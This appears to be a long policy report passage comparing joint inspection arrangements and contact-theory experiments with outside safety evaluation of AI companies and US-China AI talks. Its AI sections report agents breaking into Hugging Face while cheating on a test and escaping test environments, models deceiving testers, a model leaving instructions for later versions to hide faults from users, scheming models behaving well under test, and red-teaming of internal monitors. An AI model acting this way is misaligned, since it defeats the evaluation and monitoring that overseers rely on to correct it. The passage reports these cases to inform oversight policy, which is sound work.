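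The rules probably mattered most. Every ship needed the consent of every party, so Russia could stop the traffic by doing nothing, whereas Soviet objections in the much longer-lived Berlin air centre did not usually stop a flight. If the Istanbul agreement had registered each ship automatically unless a delegation gave a specific reason within a day, Russia would have had to invent reasons, quit or threaten the ships openly, all of which would have been harder than withholding consent. Moscow might well have refused to sign such an agreement, though, since control over which ships could sail was much of what it gained by easing the blockade.

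## Experiments on whether contact builds trust

The Russian and Ukrainian inspectors in Istanbul were civil to each other, and some Americans came home from Votkinsk with Soviet friends. It is unclear whether working together changed anyone's mind, because nobody compared these people with similar colleagues who had stayed at home. Social scientists have made such comparisons with students, factory workers, footballers and army recruits. Most of their trials measure how participants treat the people they worked with, or what they think of those people's group, and almost none can show whether a government would act differently.

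### Allport's four conditions

In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the American psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact between hostile groups reduces prejudice when the groups have equal status in the situation, share common goals, cooperate to reach them, and have the support of authorities, law or custom. He did not expect much from contact alone. *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) quotes his warning that with casual contact, "the more contact the more trouble".

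The mixed crews in Colorado came close to meeting all four conditions. Each crew had three officers from each side, both countries wanted to avoid mistaking a computer fault for an attack, the officers discussed what they saw, and their defence ministers had signed the agreement. Equal status was the condition they met least well, since all the electronic data was American.

Inspectors and their hosts fit the theory less well. At Votkinsk, the Americans were looking for banned missiles and the Soviets wanted their railcars to leave on time, so they cooperated on measurements without sharing a goal. In the telephone room at Soledar, officers worked together on a ceasefire while their governments backed opposite sides in the fighting.

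### How large is the effect?

The theory's best-known support is a 2006 review by Pettigrew and Tropp, *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory*, which combined 515 studies covering about 250,000 people. It found that contact typically reduced prejudice, both toward the people met and toward their group as a whole. Allport's conditions seemed to help but were not essential.

Most of those studies could not show that contact caused lower prejudice, because less prejudiced people may seek more contact. Surveys made up 71% of the studies, and another 24% compared groups that researchers had not formed at random.

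Paluck, Green and Green therefore kept only trials that assigned contact at random and measured the results at least a day after the contact began. They found 27, of which 24 reported a benefit. But effects tended to be smaller in the larger trials, which suggests that small trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished. The average effect was close to zero in the three trials whose researchers had published a detailed analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

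In *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, Lowe (2025) reviewed 41 trials that researchers had publicly registered before analysing the results. In the 25 that isolated contact from other influences, such as job training, the average effect was about a fifth of the size that Paluck, Green and Green had found.

The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. The last column shows where contact would move someone who started in the middle of a group of 100 people ranked from most to least prejudiced, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

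| Review | Evidence | Average effect | New rank out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515 studies, mostly surveys | 0.43 | 67 |
| Paluck, Green and Green | 27 randomised trials with delayed measurement | 0.39 | 65 |
| Lowe | 25 registered trials that isolated contact | 0.08 | 53 |

Even the middle figure may overstate the effect of contact on rival officers, because it includes trials on prejudice against disabled people, which found much larger effects. The average effect for ethnic, racial, religious and immigrant groups was 0.25, and none of the trials on race or ethnicity included anyone older than 25.

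### Colleagues and strangers

Kaduna, in northern Nigeria, has a history of deadly riots between Christians and Muslims. For *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?*, Scacco and Warren (2018) surveyed 849 young men from the city's poorer neighbourhoods and offered 549 of them, chosen at random, a free computer course. Some joined classes of their own religion and others joined mixed classes. The students worked mostly in pairs for 16 weeks, and the lessons included no mention of tolerance.

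The mixed classes did not reduce prejudice on any of three measures, but men in them discriminated less in a game. Each man repeatedly divided 100 naira, about 50 US cents, between himself and someone whose first name revealed his religion. Men from the single-religion classes gave about 5.5 naira less to people of the other religion than to their own. In the mixed classes the gap was about 1.6 naira. When Scacco and Warren counted only games with strangers, the gap was about half as large in the mixed classes as in the single-religion ones, but that difference was no longer statistically significant.

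Most of the difference came from the single-religion classes, whose members discriminated more than men who had taken no course. Time spent with one's own side may therefore increase discrimination. If the same holds for officers, separate floors like those at Kaesong or separate mealtimes like those at Soledar could worsen relations.

The split between colleagues and strangers was sharper in northern Iraq. In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa (2020) randomly assigned amateur football teams of Christians who had fled the Islamic State to receive either three extra Muslim players or three extra Christian players. After a two-month league, Christians from the mixed teams were 26 percentage points more likely to vote for a Muslim on another team to win a sportsmanship prize. Six months later, they were 49 points more likely to train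 with Muslims.

Mousa detected no such change outside football. Players from mixed teams were no more likely to attend a mixed dinner or to use an $8 voucher at a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul. They were also no more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbours, though they agreed more strongly that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions were arbitrary.

As a partial exception, Christians on mixed teams that reached the final became more tolerant of Muslim strangers. Mousa had not planned this comparison, so the result is only tentative. It would also be hard to reproduce in a missile-warning centre, where a successful year is one without incidents.

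Lowe found a similar pattern in the few registered trials that measured both effects on the wider group and effects that included the people participants had met. The effects on the wider group were 0.14 to 0.20 standard deviations smaller.

The two trials closest to a military posting took place in the Norwegian army, which assigned recruits to shared rooms at random for an eight-week boot camp. They had more than a thousand hours of contact, under conditions close to Allport's ideal. In one trial, according to Lowe, recruits who lived with members of ethnic minorities came to think better of immigrants' work ethic, but were no more likely to think that immigrants made Norway a better place to live. In the other, men who lived with women held more egalitarian views afterwards, but this change had disappeared six months later. These recruits were serving in the same army, so rival officers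 would probably be harder to win over.

### Which working arrangements help?

Lowe found that in-person trials meeting all four of Allport's conditions did no better on average than the rest. But comparing trials is a crude test, because they also differ in place, people and length. A few experiments varied one condition at a time, and their results are more useful for designing a joint crew.

In a cricket league that Lowe ran in India, men who had teammates from other castes treated members of those castes better afterwards. Playing against men from other castes seemed to have the opposite effect, though the estimate was imprecise. The members of a mixed crew resemble teammates in the league, while a resident inspector facing a host's escorts is closer to an opponent.

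In a factory in West Bengal, another experimenter put Hindus and Muslims on the same production teams. When the work needed constant coordination, mixing lowered output but improved the Hindus' attitudes toward Muslims. It had little effect on either when people could work largely on their own. A joint centre might face the same trade-off. Requiring an officer from each side to approve every report would make the officers depend on each other more than giving them separate screens would, but it would also take longer, which matters when leaders have ten minutes to decide.

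Equal status may help the benefits of contact last. In Mexico, supporters of rival parties worked in pairs on a ten-minute task, and only some pairs had both partners' answers count equally. People in both kinds of pair became more tolerant at first, but the effect lasted only for those in the equal pairs.

Contact can also backfire. Lowe's model predicts that about a quarter of future programmes would have negative effects, even with Allport's conditions in place. At youth camps in West Bengal, Hindu boys became less willing to play with a Muslim stranger if their team was half Muslim than if it was one-fifth Muslim. Joint crews usually have an even split like that of the half-Muslim teams, for good political reasons.

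Contact may build trust even when people don't share a room. The seven online trials in Lowe's review, most of them text chats between supporters of rival parties, had effects about 0.25 standard deviations larger than the in-person trials. The participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear, so this is not strong evidence for replacing a joint centre with a chat line. But the result weakens the case for paying for a shared building just to create goodwill.

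### From soldiers to governments

Armies that merged after civil wars offer some evidence about leaders' decisions. By one count, nearly 40% of peace settlements for the 128 civil wars between 1945 and 2006 called for combining the opposing forces. Krebs and Licklider (2016), in *Misplaced Faith in Military Integration after Civil War*, examined eleven merged armies and found little evidence that integration changed leaders' aims or kept the peace.

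Countries with more thoroughly mixed armies returned to war less often, but Krebs and Licklider argue that the same political conditions produced both the mixing and the peace. In Mozambique, for example, experts attribute the peace mainly to a military stalemate and war-weariness. Sudan went back to war after its president tried to integrate the army more deeply. Eleven case studies can't rule out a modest benefit, but they don't support the hope that friendships between soldiers will restrain governments.

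Burundi shows how the results can differ between individual soldiers and the army as a whole. Samii (2013), in *Perils or Promise of Ethnic Integration?*, studied its army after an ethnic civil war and found that integration could reduce prejudice among soldiers. But Good Authority, a political science website, argued that nobody could know whether such an army was united until a national crisis, like the one in May 2015 when some Burundian officers attempted a coup. Steinbruner had a similar worry about missile-warning centres that earn their reputation in quiet years.

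Personal contacts can still help once governments want to cooperate. For example, the nuclear test scientists' contacts helped when the two countries set up exchanges on warhead safety.

### When inspectors become friends

Kindness towards colleagues is welcome in a warning centre, but it can make an inspector less careful. An inspector who has worked beside the same escorts for two years may honestly believe an excuse for a missing document that a newcomer would question.

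The contact trials did not test this directly. Mousa's prize vote comes closest, because players had to judge other people's conduct. Christians from mixed teams judged Muslims more favourably, but contact may have corrected an old bias instead of creating a new one.

A little leniency could matter a great deal. Take again the invented case in which an honest host passes 95% of the time, a cheat passes 20% of the time, and a clean report cuts suspicion from 10% to about 2.3%. If friendship doubled the cheat's chance of passing to 40%, the same report should lower suspicion only to about 4.5%:

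(0.10 × 0.40) ÷ (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 4.5%

Joint staffing does not always lead to leniency. Four decades in the Berlin air centre did not make American officials interpret Soviet behaviour more generously. The risk is probably greater when both governments want a clean record, as critics fear is the case with Argentina and Brazil. Familiarity can also help inspectors, who are more likely to notice changes in a plant they know well.

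The usual way to keep inspectors from becoming too close to their hosts is to rotate them. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 similarly requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step down after five years.

Rotation breaks up some of the working relationships that make a joint team useful. A crew with three officers from each country contains nine cross-national pairs. Replacing all three visiting officers at once breaks every pair, while replacing one leaves six intact. Staggered postings are therefore better than replacing them all together. At Votkinsk, two American commanders took turns, so the Soviets always dealt with someone they knew. A facility could also keep its liaison staff in place for years and rotate only the people who sign the findings.

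If contact mostly changes the people who experience it, rotating staff also helps build trust more widely, because more people take part. Six posts with two-year tours would give 30 officers the experience in ten years, and a few of them might later reach senior positions.

### What carries over to a joint facility

The trials give good reason to expect that working in a joint facility will improve cooperation among its staff, especially if they share a goal, depend on each other and have an equal say. This is useful because officers who get on well may be quicker to ask about a strange reading and readier to accept an honest answer.

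There is much less reason to expect staff to go home with a better opinion of the other country. The people in these trials were mostly young civilians who could keep seeing each other afterwards, whereas officers work under orders, guard secrets from their foreign colleagues and usually go home when the posting ends. No trial in these reviews assigned officers of rival states to work together.

A joint facility would also be too small to settle the question. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, a simple trial needs about 2,450 people in each group:

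2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.08² = 2,450

Eighteen Russian officers served in Colorado. Comparing them with 18 officers who stayed in Russia could have reliably detected only an effect of about 0.93 standard deviations or larger, more than ten times Lowe's average effect.

Governments should be especially careful about treating the friendliness of another state's officers as evidence of that state's good faith. A state that planned to cheat could choose likeable officers as easily as an honest one could, and it might not tell them about the cheating. Their warmth would then be genuine but would reveal almost nothing about their government's intentions.

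## Outside evaluators and rival testers inside AI companies

AI companies have tried parts of joint staffing but have not combined them. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic, two rival American developers, tested each other's models from their own offices. In autumn 2026 both companies opened internal systems to outside researchers. The researchers work for third parties, not a competitor, so their presence reassures a rival only if the rival trusts them.

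### What a safety test looks for

An evaluator gives a model questions or simulated situations and studies what it does. Some tests measure what the model can do, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that after a worrying result, the developer may disclose the problem, postpone a release or make the model refuse certain requests. Evaluators may also examine the company's own safety procedures.

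Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that such results often reveal little beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, added that it is even less certain how far results apply when evaluators test several AI systems working together rather than a single model.

Time and access also limit the tests. Some outside reviewers have had less than a week with a model before its release, while others have had more than 20 working days. A reviewer with more time can design new tests and repeat the ones that gave odd results.

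### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on models that the other had already released. They used an API, which lets a customer's software send questions to a model and receive answers, and relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. According to Mint, Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken rules, while OpenAI's were more likely to help with requests that could cause real harm.

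Each company therefore learned of a weakness to fix. A competitor has less reason than a friendly neighbour to overlook a fault, though it has a commercial reason to exaggerate one. The comparison was also uneven, because a developer may already have trained its own models to avoid the problems its tests look for. The testers worked with models that had already been released, so they could not have stopped a dangerous one from reaching the public.

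In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models through their APIs. The deal was close but not signed, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. Under the proposed terms, neither company would keep data from the tests.

That last condition would help stop a tester from using a rival's answers to train a competing model, a practice called distillation. But it could make disputes harder to settle. If Anthropic's testers reported a dangerous answer and then deleted it, they would need OpenAI's copy to prove what the model had written. At Votkinsk, each country kept an original of the monthly inspection report. Two AI companies could similarly leave a sealed copy of the test records with a third party.

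### METR's desks at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI developers to slow down and admit outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to give evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies were under pressure over their own AI agents. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's agents had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems.

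Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had admitted six researchers from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on AI alignment, the problem of making models act as their developers intend.

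The METR team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models' neural networks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the design because evaluators may also work for other developers. The company says that when an assessment needs such details, it will generally try to share them after an internal review.

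METR may publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what was redacted. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says that in earlier negotiations both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic later became more flexible.

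Anthropic is setting up three tiers of outside evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

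Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators post examiners permanently inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners have the legal authority to stay even if the bank wants them gone, and METR does not. METR also lacks the protection that reciprocity gave the inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna.

An evaluator that works with several rival companies has to keep each company's secrets from the others. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

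These secrets also make an evaluator a target for attackers. In August 2026 METR disclosed that earlier that year attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its public-facing computer systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### Four assignments at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It gave each one fixed questions to answer and the material needed to answer them, whereas Anthropic had given METR broad access to look for problems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the assignments.

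| Assessor | Assignment |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitoring |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks, which can also reward cheating. Within the chosen training run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked much like contract work.

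Apollo Research has the most fully described assignment. Six of its staff will spend four months checking four claims:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke it into doing so.
3. Models have not tried to do so during use inside OpenAI.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a clean record means little if the monitors would have missed an attempt. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

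Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

A stricter rule covers conversations with staff. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo cannot publish this on the engineer's word alone. It must confirm the fact independently, perhaps from a gap in the logs, or get a formal statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also alerts the company to what an employee has revealed.

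Critics said the scheme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wanted to report a problem quietly would have little protection.

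OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the list. It said there were no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and the work they would do, but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise.

### Why evaluators want to see the training

By the time a finished model is tested, the developer's staff have often begun using it. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public release was therefore an inadequate way to manage the risk. The attack on Hugging Face illustrates this problem, since the agents were working inside OpenAI and not for its customers.

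Apollo Research wants outsiders to assess training runs as well. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its developers. A scheming model that recognises a test might behave well until the test is over, so good answers alone would not rule out scheming. Training records can show what the developer rewarded and when a suspicious habit first appeared. For example, The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports that OpenAI discovered that GPT-5.6 Sol had, during training, left instructions for later versions of itself to hide mistakes and unwanted behaviour from users.

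Apollo proposes that a third-party evaluator examine the sensitive records and publish only its conclusion. The evaluator would do the job of an information barrier in a warhead inspection. People can notice problems that a machine with six yes-or-no tests would miss. But they remember what they have seen, so the host has to trust them not to reveal it after they leave.

Apollo concedes that a developer knows its own training runs much better than an outsider could. But it argues that detecting scheming takes different skills from building models, and that one group of specialists could apply those skills at many companies. This would work only if outside assessment became normal. Specialists with access to only one cooperative developer would have nothing to compare their findings with, and the less cooperative developers might be the ones that most needed checking.

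### What METR learned about Anthropic's research

The clearest evidence of what access can add comes from a METR investigation that began before the embedded scheme and was separate from it. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Faster research leaves less time to find and fix the dangers of each new model.

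Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal surveys and records of how much its AI agents were used. METR also interviewed roughly 15 key staff about topics agreed in advance, which excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant data.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. If the causes simply add up, the pace without that help would have been only about 1.2 times the old one:

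2 − 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.2

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but it was less sure how to interpret the surveys. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that employees, on average, thought the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

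Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 times the old pace. When METR added newer, unreleased models, the estimate rose to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Adding these models changed how analysts could interpret the trend more than it changed the estimate. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models made that explanation much harder to defend.

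The investigation also changed the evaluators' minds. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Most of the Cold War arrangements lack this kind of evidence, a dated change of mind that can be traced to what visitors saw on site. The estimate could still be wrong, because the index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress, and because improvement in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

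METR has been willing to criticise its host. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. In November, METR compared the public and private versions of the August report, along with other internal data. It found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An outsider with only the public version could hardly have discovered this.

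### What the redactions cost

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. The terms of the investigation allowed Anthropic to redact anything, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose only that it had relied on redacted material and what kind of access it had received.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, making the danger worse. This is a reasonable argument for withholding a training method, but a less persuasive one for withholding an overall estimate of risk. Readers cannot tell how much of the redacted material was of each kind.

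The Russians in Colorado received only what the Americans chose to send, whereas METR saw a great deal of the evidence but then could not show it to others. Seeing the evidence protects METR's judgement, but everyone else has to take METR's word. A rival company probably would not do so, at least on a question that affected its own plans.

The embedded team has better terms, because Anthropic must now fit each redaction into a narrow category. But Anthropic still treats details of training and computing power as trade secrets, so many of the same pages might be redacted in a similar report.

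A right to block whole reports, which Anthropic keeps over its lowest tier, creates a different problem. Take again the invented case of 1,000 hosts, 100 of them violators, and think of the violators as unsafe developers. Reviewers would give a bad report to 80 of the unsafe developers and, by mistake, to 45 of the 900 safe ones. Suppose every developer with a bad report blocked it. A reader who knew that a review had taken place and saw no report should then put the chance that the developer was unsafe at:

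80 ÷ (80 + 45) = 64%

A reader who had never heard of the review would still think the chance was 10%. Companies would therefore gain much less from blocking a report if they had to announce every review and its due date in advance.

### Money, numbers and goodwill

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, which it needs for both its evaluations and its other research. A company that disliked METR's findings could therefore hurt its work by withdrawing either, without reducing its funding.

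Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, has closer ties to the developer it assesses. Anthropic will pay for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide cites an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic's own criteria call for evaluators who do not depend on it financially. Anthropic replies that standards for funding are not yet settled, and it is discussing trials with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

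Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs raised a more practical objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents while important material went unread. Apollo's pilot faces the same limit, since six people working for four months provide 24 months of work, or six months for each of the four claims.

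Small teams can find faults. In early 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Finding nothing in three weeks would have shown much less, because the tester may have looked in the wrong place. A team of six can expose a developer's carelessness, but it is probably too small to confirm that a developer has been careful. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments complement a company's internal safety work and cannot replace it.

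The companies also choose their evaluators and can narrow or end their access. OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo for security, technical or intellectual property reasons. Publicity offers some protection, since a company that expelled METR would have to explain why. But publicity did not stop Russia's obstruction in Istanbul.

### What the White House accord requires

President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page text asks companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable of their time, to set up four layers of control:

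1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. OpenAI has presented its four assessments as part of meeting the accord.

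The third layer commits the companies to admit an outside auditor, but not a rival. The auditor judges whether a company's controls are working, and a company could meet this commitment while giving the auditor much less access than METR has at Anthropic. The auditor's reports go to the board, and Mascellino mentions no duty to publish them.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though a company that ignored it would risk its reputation. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

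### Competition law and cooperation between rivals

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that tested each other's unreleased models could learn what a rival was about to sell and when. If they then agreed to delay a dangerous model, customers would lose a product they might have bought, and a regulator might ask whether safety was the real reason. Testing models already on sale reveals less and is easier to defend. Using a third party is also easier to defend, because it can examine two companies without telling either what the other is planning.

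On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. He compared this work to cooperation among airlines (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The comparison fits sharing information about accidents better than it fits a joint decision to hold back a product.

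Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. As described, the exemption would cover many cross-testing results, but it is unclear whether it would cover an agreement to delay a release because of them. The proposal had gone into the annual defence bill by mid-September, when Congress looked unlikely to pass any such measure before the end of the year.

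## The United States and China on joint AI testing

American companies that test each other's models answer to the same courts and can share their secrets with an outside evaluator they both accept. The United States and China have neither advantage. Their governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Their published outcomes do not include a jointly staffed test facility, and there is no public sign that either government has proposed one. The closest item on their agenda is an exchange of advice on how to test models before release.

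### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology companies. The meeting produced no joint statement, and the two governments held no second round before President Joe Biden left office. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

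Donald Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026. The following week, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI during trade talks in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The next day he said he also wanted the two sides to agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*).

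At the Washington summit later that week, the two governments agreed to the proposal in principle. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", a further exchange by November and a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that they did not sign a formal AI agreement.

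On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two countries could share such methods without either letting the other test its models.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the Chinese account of their talks promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. In Washington the next day, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that there were no details of what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed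 that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

The two governments had confirmed a separate date, 27 November, for the officials' own dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether that meeting took place.

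The Chinese commerce ministry described the September round as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This arrangement puts senior officials in charge of the AI talks and gives them a reason to keep meeting, but it also exposes the talks to trade disputes. In the days before Shenzhen, Washington tightened its restrictions on the technology China needs for AI, and the Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Either government could hold up AI meetings over chips or rare earths, as Russia held up grain ships in Istanbul because it wanted to export ammonia.

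### Who would send an alert?

Neither government had said publicly by mid-November who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two governments may not need a shared room, since the American and Russian risk reduction centres have exchanged notices from separate offices for decades.

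Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks such a channel could work without strategic trust because both countries have the same vulnerabilities. He recommends named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures to help establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report his view alongside a discouraging precedent. US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

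Company employees will often be the first to notice an AI incident, a problem that missile launches do not pose. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan lacks private-sector involvement. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked a Chinese bank instead, the US government could have warned China only after OpenAI noticed and reported the attack.

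OpenAI might have hesitated to report the incident, since it would have been admitting a serious failure. Bessent wants AI developers to be liable for what their agents do, which is reasonable but gives them another reason to delay reporting. American officials might also have hesitated to tell a rival what the agents could do. A rule requiring companies to report incidents quickly would probably help the channel more than having Chinese and American officers work side by side, because the officers could pass on only what their governments knew.

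### How allied institutes test together

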